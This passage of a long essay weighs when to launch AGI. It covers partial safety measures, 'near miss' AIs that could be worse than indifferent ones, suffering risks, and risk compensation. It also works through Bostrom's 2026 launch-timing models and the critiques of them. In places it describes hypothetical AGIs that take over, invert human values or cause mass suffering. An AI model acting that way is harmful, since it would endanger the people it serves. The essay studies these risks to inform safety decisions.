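When h is tiny compared with H, this is roughly f < 1 − L, so the measure helps if it makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be after the early accident. For example, if the accident had a 30 percent chance of changing people's course, the measure would only have to bring the chance of catastrophe below 70 percent. But if catastrophe were certain even with the measure, as it is for the climber, preventing the accident would be a mistake unless the accident had almost no chance of changing people's course. With 10,000 deaths in the accident and eight billion in the catastrophe, a one in 800,000 chance of changing their course would be enough to justify letting the accident happen.

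The argument is also weaker once a failure could kill everyone. When a climber is already high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument applies only up to the maximum amount of damage, if there is one. A team about to launch an AGI may already be at that point. If its system is going to kill everyone, a precaution that delays this by ten years gives everyone ten more years of life. The chalk is therefore a better comparison for the safety work that helps companies get from today's systems to AGI than for a last precaution before launch.

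On LessWrong, a commenter on the abstract by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne objected that they had missed the main safety measure under discussion, a pause or halt. Halting makes AI less powerful when it first fails, so the argument's third premise does not hold for it. The philosophers would not necessarily disagree, since they list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible implications of their argument. Another commenter, who thought the argument excellent, noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising alignment method. If so, withholding partial safety measures may not stop them from building more powerful AI.

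### Missing by a little

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that there is a limit to the damage an AI could do, because it could torture people forever instead of killing them. A much earlier draft post on LessWrong, *The AI design space near the FAI* (FAI stands for Friendly AI), argues that a nearly Friendly AI could be more dangerous than one whose makers never tried to make it Friendly. One of its examples is an AI that loves humanity but decides to put us all down like a sick old dog, using a virus that causes intense happiness until death. Another is an AI that cuts each person's brain in two because the halves want slightly different things. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do anything so elaborate.

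The post also argues that indifferent AIs may be less deadly than people think. Evolution had no concern for other species, yet it produced humans, who protect endangered animals and sign treaties against whaling. This is weak evidence because it is a single case, and a commenter replied that friendliness played a part in the evolution of social primates. But the point about near misses doesn't depend on it. Even if an indifferent AI would certainly kill everyone, an AI that tried to look after people in a distorted way could be worse.

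Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, gives a simplified example on his website Reducing Suffering. An AGI has a perfect mathematical description of human values and orders to maximise them. A stray cosmic ray changes a plus sign to a minus, so the AGI minimises them instead and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. The same error would have been much less dangerous if the AGI's makers had not described human values at all, because a more accurate description lets it produce the opposite more precisely.

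Engineers could protect the memory against cosmic rays and compare descriptions written by separate teams. But people make sign errors too. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that a fraudulent email to its chairman, John Podesta, was "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that gibberish would have done less harm than this almost correct reply.

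In Tomasik's other example, people ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The goal is not reversed, but the AGI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates enormous numbers of minds with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. There would be far less suffering than in the first example, because the suffering is a side effect rather than the aim. The outcome could still be terrible, and a system indifferent to minds would have no reason to produce it deliberately.

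Better alignment research could make near misses more common before it makes them rarer. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0 or 100 percent and the most somewhere in between. A near miss is almost impossible without alignment research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and impossible if the research is perfect. The risk peaks somewhere between the two, so whether more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak we are on.

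### Worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor (2017) use the term *suffering risks*, or s-risks, for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. *Existential risk* often means mainly the risk of human extinction, which can hide large differences between bad futures. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) points out that humanity could survive without reaching a utopia, and that some futures without humans could contain vastly more suffering than others.

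This matters to the rule for launching because the earlier examples scored every catastrophe at 0. The team's system had a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and was worth 60 points, against 20 for a careless rival's. If one in a hundred of the team's failures is a near miss scoring −10,000, a hundred times as bad as success is good, the average failure scores −100. The launch is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points, the same as the rival's if the rival's failures simply kill everyone. But if only one failure in 10,000 is a near miss, the launch is worth 59.6 points and the danger barely affects the decision.

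People's values affect the scores as much as the odds do. Someone who wants a universe full of happiness has a lot to gain from alignment, because the universe now contains little of the happiness it could. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has less to gain and much more to lose. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. For someone who cares only about suffering, giving an AGI that same concern would then do more harm than good if the chance of a reversed sign were more than one in a million. He calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't endorse its conclusion, partly because concern for suffering also leads people to study such risks.

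The odds are hard to estimate. Sotala and Gloor consider suffering risks comparable in probability to extinction, but their category includes much more than near misses. In the discussion of the draft post, one commenter thought people were far too unreliable to get close to a Friendly AI, and that they were "far, far more likely" to build one that just killed everyone. This follows from the small-target argument, since most misses of a tiny target will be wide. But developers are not aiming at random, and the better their aim, the more of their misses will be close. Another commenter thought all the post's examples of nearly Friendly AIs sounded better than dying.

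Even people who took this danger seriously were cautious about it. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion of Karnofsky's criticism of the institute, a commenter tentatively argued that an attempt at Friendliness was more likely than ordinary AGI research to produce an outcome worse than a universe without minds. Someone replied that this would require a pretty specific kind of failure. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that "most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly", with some speculative exceptions. Tomasik hopes his reversed-sign scenario is unrealistic, and he isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AGI that roughly shared human values might avoid creating the worst agony, while an indifferent one might simulate suffering creatures whenever that was useful.

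An attempt at alignment is still worthwhile if the expected benefit from a greater chance of success exceeds the expected harm from near misses. On the scores above, raising the chance of success by ten percentage points offsets an extra 0.1 percent chance of a near miss at −10,000. To reduce the danger directly, Tomasik also recommends research on a principle called separation from hyperexistential risk, which means keeping a design well away from any that could produce a fate worse than death. For example, a limited AGI that carries out one task doesn't need a full description of human values, so a reversed sign couldn't give it a detailed description of what people dread.

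An AGI can also make things worse by obeying the wrong person. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe by taking over, and an aligned one could cause a catastrophe by giving its users a powerful means of doing harm. *Aligned* here means only that the AGI tries to do what its designers or users want, so an aligned AGI still needs security and limits on who may give it orders.

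### Precautions that encourage a launch

Precautions can change what people do with a system as well as what the system does. *Risk compensation* means taking more risks because something has become safer. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the harm.

The chance that a system causes a catastrophe is the chance that someone launches it times the chance that the launch goes wrong. A precaution might, for example, reduce the second figure from 40 to 30 percent.

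| Chance of launch without the precaution | Chance of launch with it | Catastrophe without the precaution | Catastrophe with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent | 24 percent |
| 60 percent | 80 percent | 24 percent | 24 percent |
| 90 percent | 100 percent | 36 percent | 30 percent |

A precaution that removes a quarter of the risk makes a catastrophe more likely if it raises the chance of launch by more than a third. Launching more often can still be reasonable if the people launching the system bear all the risk and judge it correctly, because the precaution has made launching a better bet. It becomes a problem when others share the risk, or when the precaution seems to work better than it does.

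*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the case where others share the risk. Two states race to deploy a dangerous technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version that it understands better, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing the race.

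In one example, the states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, neither state uses that version until it has fully mastered the technology. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind still holds back. Below about 17 percent, both always use it. Reducing the risk of each use from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. These are the safest outcomes the states could reach at each level of risk, so the effect doesn't depend on a failure to coordinate.

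Past a certain level of safety, however, further improvements always reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this level is lower when the states are more hostile. Bitter rivals would have used the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer changes their behaviour less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that the danger of making the outcome worse is greatest when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. Partial safety is therefore more likely to help in the situation that worried Legg, where somebody careless will launch whatever happens.

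A more recent model suggests that compensation may cancel only part of the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers companies that choose what share of their computing power to use for research. When safety work becomes more effective, they race faster, and in one case the share used for research rises from 50 to 61 percent. The faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. The companies don't slow down when safety work becomes less effective, either. At three quarters of its normal effectiveness, they use 95 percent of their computing power for research and face an 89 percent risk. These results come from assumptions about what companies want, not from observing companies.

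*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives a little evidence about how people respond to danger. Its human players often chose unsafe development at every level of risk, even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 percent. If developers are equally willing to take risks, a precaution would encourage fewer extra launches, because many developers would launch without it.

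Weak safety rules can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the companies that make general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it. Its remedy is a suitable minimum standard for both groups, which commits each to safety and leads to safer and better products than regulating only one group or neither.

A precaution can also mislead the people deciding whether to launch. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes problems that company leaders and governments can recognise from those that are obscure or hard to understand. Leaders are unlikely to allow a launch while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may allow one while a hidden problem remains. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the launch forward and leaves less time to find and solve the hidden ones. Suppose a sound solution to a visible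 problem moves the launch from year ten to year five, and the chance that a hidden problem causes a catastrophe is 40 percent if the launch is in year five and 20 percent if it is in year ten. The solution then doubles the risk from the hidden problem.

Commenters questioned whether visible problems stop launches. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will launch anyway, leaving a visible problem unsolved only makes the launch more dangerous. Christiano also argued, as Dai summarises him, that researchers may have to solve visible problems first to gain the skills they need for harder ones. Dai advises making hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Unlike a partial fix, this gives leaders a reason to wait. But if leaders ignore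 the problems they can see, showing them more may not help.

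## What is lost by waiting, and to whom

Giving leaders a reason to wait helps only if waiting does more good than harm, and the harm depends on whose lives we count. In 2003, Bostrom made the classic argument that a delay hardly matters compared with safety. In 2026, he argued that a long delay could greatly harm people alive today.

### Empty galaxies

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that stars are giving off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people living good lives, so we lose a year of such lives for every year before we spread through space. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. He assumes that machines around one star could perform 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then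 support 10^38 human minds at once. If each lives for about a century, roughly 10^29 lives are lost for every second of delay.

For readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with biological humans only. Assuming ten billion of them around an average star, he still finds a loss of more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for building AGI as fast as possible. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses the same amount on average. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point reduction in risk worth more than ten million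 years of delay. At that rate, holding AGI back for ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by just one in 100 million.

This argument depends on how much weight we give to later lives, not on the exact number of stars or lives. Bostrom says his conclusion holds even with some discounting of the future, but it would fail at a steady rate of even 1 percent a year. Each year of delay would then take about 1 percent off the value of everything that follows, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of delay instead of ten million. Most philosophers who hold the impersonal view reject such discounting because they think a person's life is not worth less if it happens later.

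### Staying exposed to other disasters

On the impersonal view, a more serious danger of delay, even without discounting, is that something else may destroy us first. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Until we have one, we remain exposed to such threats, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive.

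Suppose these threats have a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending humanity's future, and that a safe AGI would remove them. A ten-year wait then lowers the probability of survival by about one percentage point. That is a million times the loss from ten years of unused starlight, but small compared with the risks in the launch debate. In the earlier example, ten years of safety work reduced the probability of catastrophe from 40 to 10 percent. If the team launches now, humanity has a 60 percent probability of surviving. If the team waits, the probability is 90 percent times the chance that nothing else destroys us in the meantime. Waiting is better as long as that chance is above two thirds, so the other dangers would have to reach about 4 percent a year to justify launching at once.

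Only the dangers that AGI would remove should count towards this figure, and some of those may come from AI itself. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply after AGI becomes possible but before anyone fully deploys it, they are more likely to rise than fall, because systems just short of AGI could spread bioweapons or provoke a major war. This is a stronger reason not to linger at that stage than to hurry towards it.

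Disasters short of extinction matter more on the person-affecting view. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity might make little difference to the next billion years if the survivors rebuilt, but for people now alive it would be half as bad as extinction. In the forum discussion of his paper, Bostrom gives this as another reason existing people have an interest in speed.

### The people who die during a delay

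Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, which comes to 62 million a year. He expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and restore the old to youthful health. If he is right, a year's delay means that tens of millions of people die before they can be cured. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

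Bostrom had seen the problem in 2003, and the last part of *Astronomical Waste* takes the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of us, and Bostrom ranks it with poverty, hunger and disease as one very large tragedy among several. But he thought it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1 percent chance that some people now alive will live that long. Those people would lose an enormous amount by dying too early, whether from a catastrophe or from old age. Anyone who takes the person-affecting view therefore has to weigh speed against safety.

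The 2026 paper compares launching a superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe coronary disease may have only months to live, and the risk of a fatal heart attack rises a little every day. A bypass operation could kill the patient, but if it works it brings many years of better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers had used, because refusing the operation, unlike refusing to play roulette, leaves a person in danger.

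The comparison fits each person's situation, since all of us will die of something, but it doesn't fit humanity's, because humanity isn't dying of old age and new people have always replaced the dead. As a commenter on the paper objected, if this operation fails, it also kills everyone else and ends any chance of later generations.

We can measure how a delay affects existing people by counting expected deaths. In the earlier example, launching at once carries a 40 percent risk, which for eight billion people means 3.2 billion expected deaths. If the team waits ten years, about 620 million people die in the meantime. The remaining 7.4 billion then face a 10 percent risk, which adds about 740 million expected deaths, for a total of roughly 1.4 billion. So waiting is much better in this case, even if we count only people alive today. It would still be slightly better if ten years of work reduced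 the risk only to 34 percent, but at 36 percent it would be better to launch at once.

For existing people, each year of delay is therefore at most about as bad as 0.8 percentage points of extra risk. On the impersonal view, without discounting or background hazards, a year of delay is as bad as one ten-millionth of a percentage point of extra risk.

Bostrom's timing models imply a greater loss from delay than this. They give everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, because that rate yields an average of 40 remaining years. Among eight billion people, it would also mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most real deaths come late in life, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the models imply.

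### Launch now or never

Bostrom's most quoted result comes from a simpler choice, in which we either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it, and that the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

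The 40 years are roughly life expectancy at birth worldwide, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years are how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. Bostrom considers this figure cautious, because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections. He told forum readers that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point.

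On this test, even a very gloomy forecaster should favour launching over never launching. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, which is alarming but nowhere near 97. The test makes several assumptions, however:

- Everyone alive gets the treatment, and gets it soon after the launch.
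- Medicine would make no comparable progress without superintelligence.
- A year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year.
- A failed launch kills people but does nothing worse to them.
- Nothing matters except how long existing people live.
- Launching later, when the system is safer, is not an option.

The limit falls a long way if some of these assumptions are wrong. Each row of the table changes one assumption and holds the others fixed.

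| Change to the assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| None | 97 percent |
| Extra years are worth less the longer a life already is | 93 percent |
| Only one person in ten gets the treatment | 77 percent |
| Medicine has an even chance of achieving the same without AGI | 49 percent |
| People discount future years at 3 percent a year | 44 percent |
| Superintelligence adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | 33 percent |

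The 93 percent uses Bostrom's middle setting for how quickly extra years lose value. Some loss of this kind is realistic, since few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die at once, but it lowers the limit much less than discounting future years does. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing, and even a life of a million years would raise the limit only to 45 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 72 percent. Irving's 50 percent is above some of these limits and below others, so the choice between launching now and never launching depends on assumptions about which reasonable people differ.

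A commenter complained that Bostrom models the rate of safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom does say that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most of us could expect to be alive to see it. In reply to comments, he said that longevity research had been slow so far but that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up, though he gave no numbers. He also discussed cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that present techniques already preserve enough for this, but hardly anyone signs up.

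Even Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to wait forever, but the comparison with never launching still matters because some people fear that a delay would become permanent. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, and considers never having superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. If a pause had a 10 percent chance of lasting for good, existing people would lose about a tenth of what a later launch could give them. In the earlier example, that loss reduces the value of waiting but doesn't come close to reversing the decision.

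### The old and the young

People's interests conflict in ways the averages don't show. In the same example, anyone alive today has a 60 percent chance of a very long life if the team launches now. If it waits ten years, each person's chance is 90 percent times the chance of surviving the wait. A healthy 20-year-old is more than 99 percent likely to survive it, so waiting gives them a chance of about 89 percent. Someone who has only an even chance of living ten more years would have a 45 percent chance and would do better with an immediate launch. Waiting improves the odds only for people with more than a two in three chance of surviving the decade.

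Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, an approach called prioritarianism, and he argues that this strengthens the case for speed. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

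Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that the old have already had their share of life and living much beyond 70 adds little. This view favours a later launch, since the young have the most to lose from a failure. One of his reasons for rejecting it comes from a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If people value extra months that much when they are ill, he argues, they would value extra decades in good health even more.

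That answers the claim that old people don't need more life, but it doesn't show that they, or the poor, would get it. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatment. Average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and almost any risk would be too high. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who gets the benefits, except for how the launch date affects it. But the argument that speed helps the worst off needs an answer to that question, because people who can't afford today's medicines may wait many years for new ones. A hurried launch could expose them to the risk immediately and bring them the benefits much later, if at all.

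### What people want besides a long life

Most people also care what happens to others. An old woman might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait. Bostrom considers this and replies that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who don't have that time, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

They cancel only if we think of relatives who are already alive. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that ordinary people have wishes that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as wanting the world not to end or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed. He thought AI might help people understand the world, and said the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write. He also said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He had studied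 it because it might form part of a more complicated view, like one party in a parliament.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought it strange to single out the present generation. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have risked humanity's existence on very slim chances of living forever. That is an exaggeration if success would bring 1,400 years of life, since under the formula the chance of success must then be at least 3 percent. But the minimum chance falls as the number of years gained rises. If success brought a million years of life, and people didn't discount them, one chance in 25,000 would be enough.

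Bostrom answered that real governments are closer to this view than to the impersonal one. They spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they leave debts for later generations to pay. Another commenter added that, in one survey, people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the question in its plainest form. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He imagined telling politicians that everyone in the world would become infertile but otherwise live happily until they died, and was confident that nearly all the politicians would call it a catastrophe. This seems right, and a theory that counts only the lifespans of existing people has trouble explaining why.

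Even a modest concern for the future can change the decision. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect later generations. With a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice was to launch after eight months, for a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The more generous choice was to wait 11 years, which lowered life expectancy to 1,008 years and the risk from about 19 percent to 6. The commenter admitted that the method is crude, because it assumes how much people would sacrifice without taking into account what the sacrifice achieves. The result still shows that existing people could make the launch much safer by giving up a small share of their life expectancy.

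The same commenter found a more troubling consequence in one of Bostrom's footnotes, where x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A scheme certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then be acceptable under the formula. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 96 percent chance of killing everybody, because hundreds of millions of survivors could have descendants.

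Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97 percent risk acceptable on that basis would be misleading. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the scheme, and also reasons to doubt that life expectancy should decide the original question, because a team that launches at a known risk of 96 percent is doing more than letting technology advance.

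The formula also leaves out fates worse than death. For example, some commenters feared permanent servitude to the few people an AI obeys, which would be worse the longer people lived.

### Who has agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström's main complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it contains "not a word about consent", when a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his own views and was shocked to find him mostly in favour of moving quickly.

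Häggström doubts the model's assumption about what people want. If you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would dismiss the question as absurd rather than accept even 1 percent. He considers it paternalistic to reply that such people are confused about their own interests. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a version that exposes everyone to a 95 percent chance of death for their own good.

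Häggström proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, might be too much to ask.

He also accuses Bostrom of a *motte-and-bailey*, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that we should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view, which Bostrom doesn't necessarily hold. Bostrom does write that the paper supports no particular policy by itself, but he also gives a practical summary, which is to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. Kulveit had predicted that people would quote the paper loosely, as a case for hurrying. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible and said it was true of much of his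 work.

On consent, Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds. We can study what a launch would do for people without settling who should decide on it. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is not especially legitimate, so he thinks it more useful to ask how the people involved might influence it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give the companies in a position to launch any right to act on the result.

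Häggström's majority rule has its own difficulty, because a delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A dying patient who would gladly take the risk can't opt out of a worldwide pause, just as a healthy teenager can't opt out of a launch. However, supporters of a launch who are outvoted this year can ask for another vote next year, if they live that long, while opponents who are outvoted may never get to vote again. That is a reason to require broader agreement for launching than for waiting, although this doesn't help those who die before the next vote.

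## How long to wait: the models

Each year of delay means more deaths, but it also gives researchers time to make the launch safer. Several writers have turned this trade-off into formulas that give a best launch date. Their answers range from launching immediately to waiting decades, mainly because they count different losses during the wait.

### Bostrom's rule for people now alive

In the appendix to his 2026 paper, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. At a constant rate m, people live another 1/m years on average, so his figures of 40 and 1,400 years mean that m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls smoothly, so that after t years it is

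p = p₀ × e^(−rt).

Here r is the continuous rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

A person's expected remaining years are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁.

The first part is the time people live through while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch works, times the years a successful launch brings.

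To find the best date, suppose the team has waited for a while and considers waiting slightly longer. For each extra year of waiting, a person who is still alive lives one more year of ordinary life, and the chance of success rises by r × p, which is worth r × p / m₁ years. But the person also runs a risk m₀ of dying first and losing a prize worth (1 − p) / m₁ years. The team should launch when the gain equals the loss:

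1 + r × p / m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁.

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the team should launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Then p* is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or about 18.6 percent, and the wait is about 9.4 years. Average remaining life is about 910 years, compared with 700 if the team launches immediately. If the risk starts at 5 percent, it is already below 18.6 percent, so existing people would lose more from waiting than they would gain.

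The formula for p* doesn't include the starting risk, so whenever waiting is worthwhile, the risk that existing people should finally accept depends only on the death rates and the speed of safety work. A team that starts at 99 percent risk should wait almost 16 years, but still launch at the same 18.6 percent. In the earlier example, where ten years of work reduced the risk from 40 to 10 percent, the rule implies a wait of about seven years and a launch at 15 percent.

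Faster progress always lowers the accepted risk, but it doesn't always shorten the wait. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait in Bostrom's table is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent. Very slow progress isn't worth waiting for, and very fast progress soon finishes the job. (One entry in the table looks like a misprint. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, it repeats the 14.3 years given for an 80 percent risk, but the formula gives about 31.)

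The wait also depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's 2.5 percent a year overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Putting the real figure of about 0.8 percent into his formula lowers the accepted risk to 6 percent and lengthens the wait from about 9 years to 19. But 0.8 percent understates deaths over a wait that long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The right wait for them is between 9 and 19 years.

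A team following the go/no-go model will eventually launch if safety work goes as expected. The accepted risk stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it, so a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait after one year. In a discussion of the paper, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show…*, a reader objected that such a team would never launch, because the model is based only on the interests of whoever is alive at the time and would therefore recommend the same three-year wait again next year. The objection does apply to a team whose risk stays at 50 percent while it keeps expecting progress to start next year.

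### The same calculation for humanity as a whole

On the impersonal view, the main danger of waiting is that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simple model of this trade-off, in which the goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch.

If the background hazard is h a year, that chance is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p).

Waiting a little longer raises the chance of a successful launch by r × p but loses a share h of that chance to other disasters. The two balance when r × p = h × (1 − p), so the team should launch when the risk has fallen to

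p* = h / (h + r).

Suppose the starting risk is again 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, and other catastrophes have a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. The wait is then about 38 years, by which time the risk has fallen to the accepted level of about 0.9 percent. If the starting risk is 5 percent, humanity should still wait 16 years, although existing people should launch at once.

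This comparison comes from putting the same figures into both rules, which neither Bostrom nor Binder did. The next table shows the results for several launch dates. The last column includes the 0.1 percent hazard from other catastrophes.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Average remaining life of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50 percent | 700 years | 50 percent |
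| 5 years | 30 percent | 875 years | 70 percent |
| 9.4 years | 18.6 percent | 910 years | 81 percent |
| 15 years | 10 percent | 876 years | 88 percent |
| 38 years | 0.9 percent | 560 years | 95 percent |

The two rules have nearly the same form. Their results differ because the yearly loss is 2.5 percent for a person and 0.1 percent for humanity. An 18.6 percent risk would be acceptable on the impersonal view only if other catastrophes threatened humanity's existence at a rate of 2.4 percent a year.

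The table also shows that existing people lose little by waiting somewhat longer than is best for them. Their life expectancy is almost the same whether the launch is in year five or year fifteen, but humanity's chance of survival is 18 percentage points higher in year fifteen. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should therefore prefer the later date. A 38-year wait, however, would on average be worse for existing people than an immediate launch at even odds of survival, because about six in ten of them would die before the launch at the death rate Bostrom assumes.

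A commenter on Bostrom's post complained that few readers would realise how much his results depend on the person-affecting view. Bostrom names that view in his abstract, but none of his tables shows the results without it. The person-affecting and impersonal views differ most when safety work is slow, and they then support opposite decisions. With a 50 percent risk that falls by only 1 percent a year, humanity should launch at once if only existing people count, but should wait about 170 years on the impersonal view.

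Both rules also assume that the risk falls by a constant fraction, so it never reaches zero. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, assumes a linear decline instead. He guesses that the risk was 50 percent in 2022 and would fall by about one percentage point a year, so that solving alignment would take about 50 years. Delay then reduces the total risk as long as it adds less than about one percentage point a year to the risk from everything else. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year, so whether delay helps depends on threats that people create. With this linear decline and the same 0.1 percent background hazard, the impersonal view favours waiting the full 50 years. Launching at once is still better for existing people, because the first year of work would help them slightly less than the delay would harm them.

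### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds more of what people care about. A person who discounts future years at a rate d gives less weight to the centuries a launch might bring, and the accepted risk becomes

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + d + r).

A higher d always lowers this figure, so impatient people should wait longer. A launch risks the next few decades, which they value, to gain centuries that they hardly value.

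The opposite happens if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because delay then postpones the improvement. People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom models this by making each extra year worth a little less the longer a life already is, using a curve based on studies of how people value their health. The next table adds these changes one at a time to the example with a 50 percent starting risk and a 10 percent yearly fall.

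| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 9.4 years | 18.6 percent |
| People also discount the future at 3 percent a year | 11.3 years | 15 percent |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25 percent |
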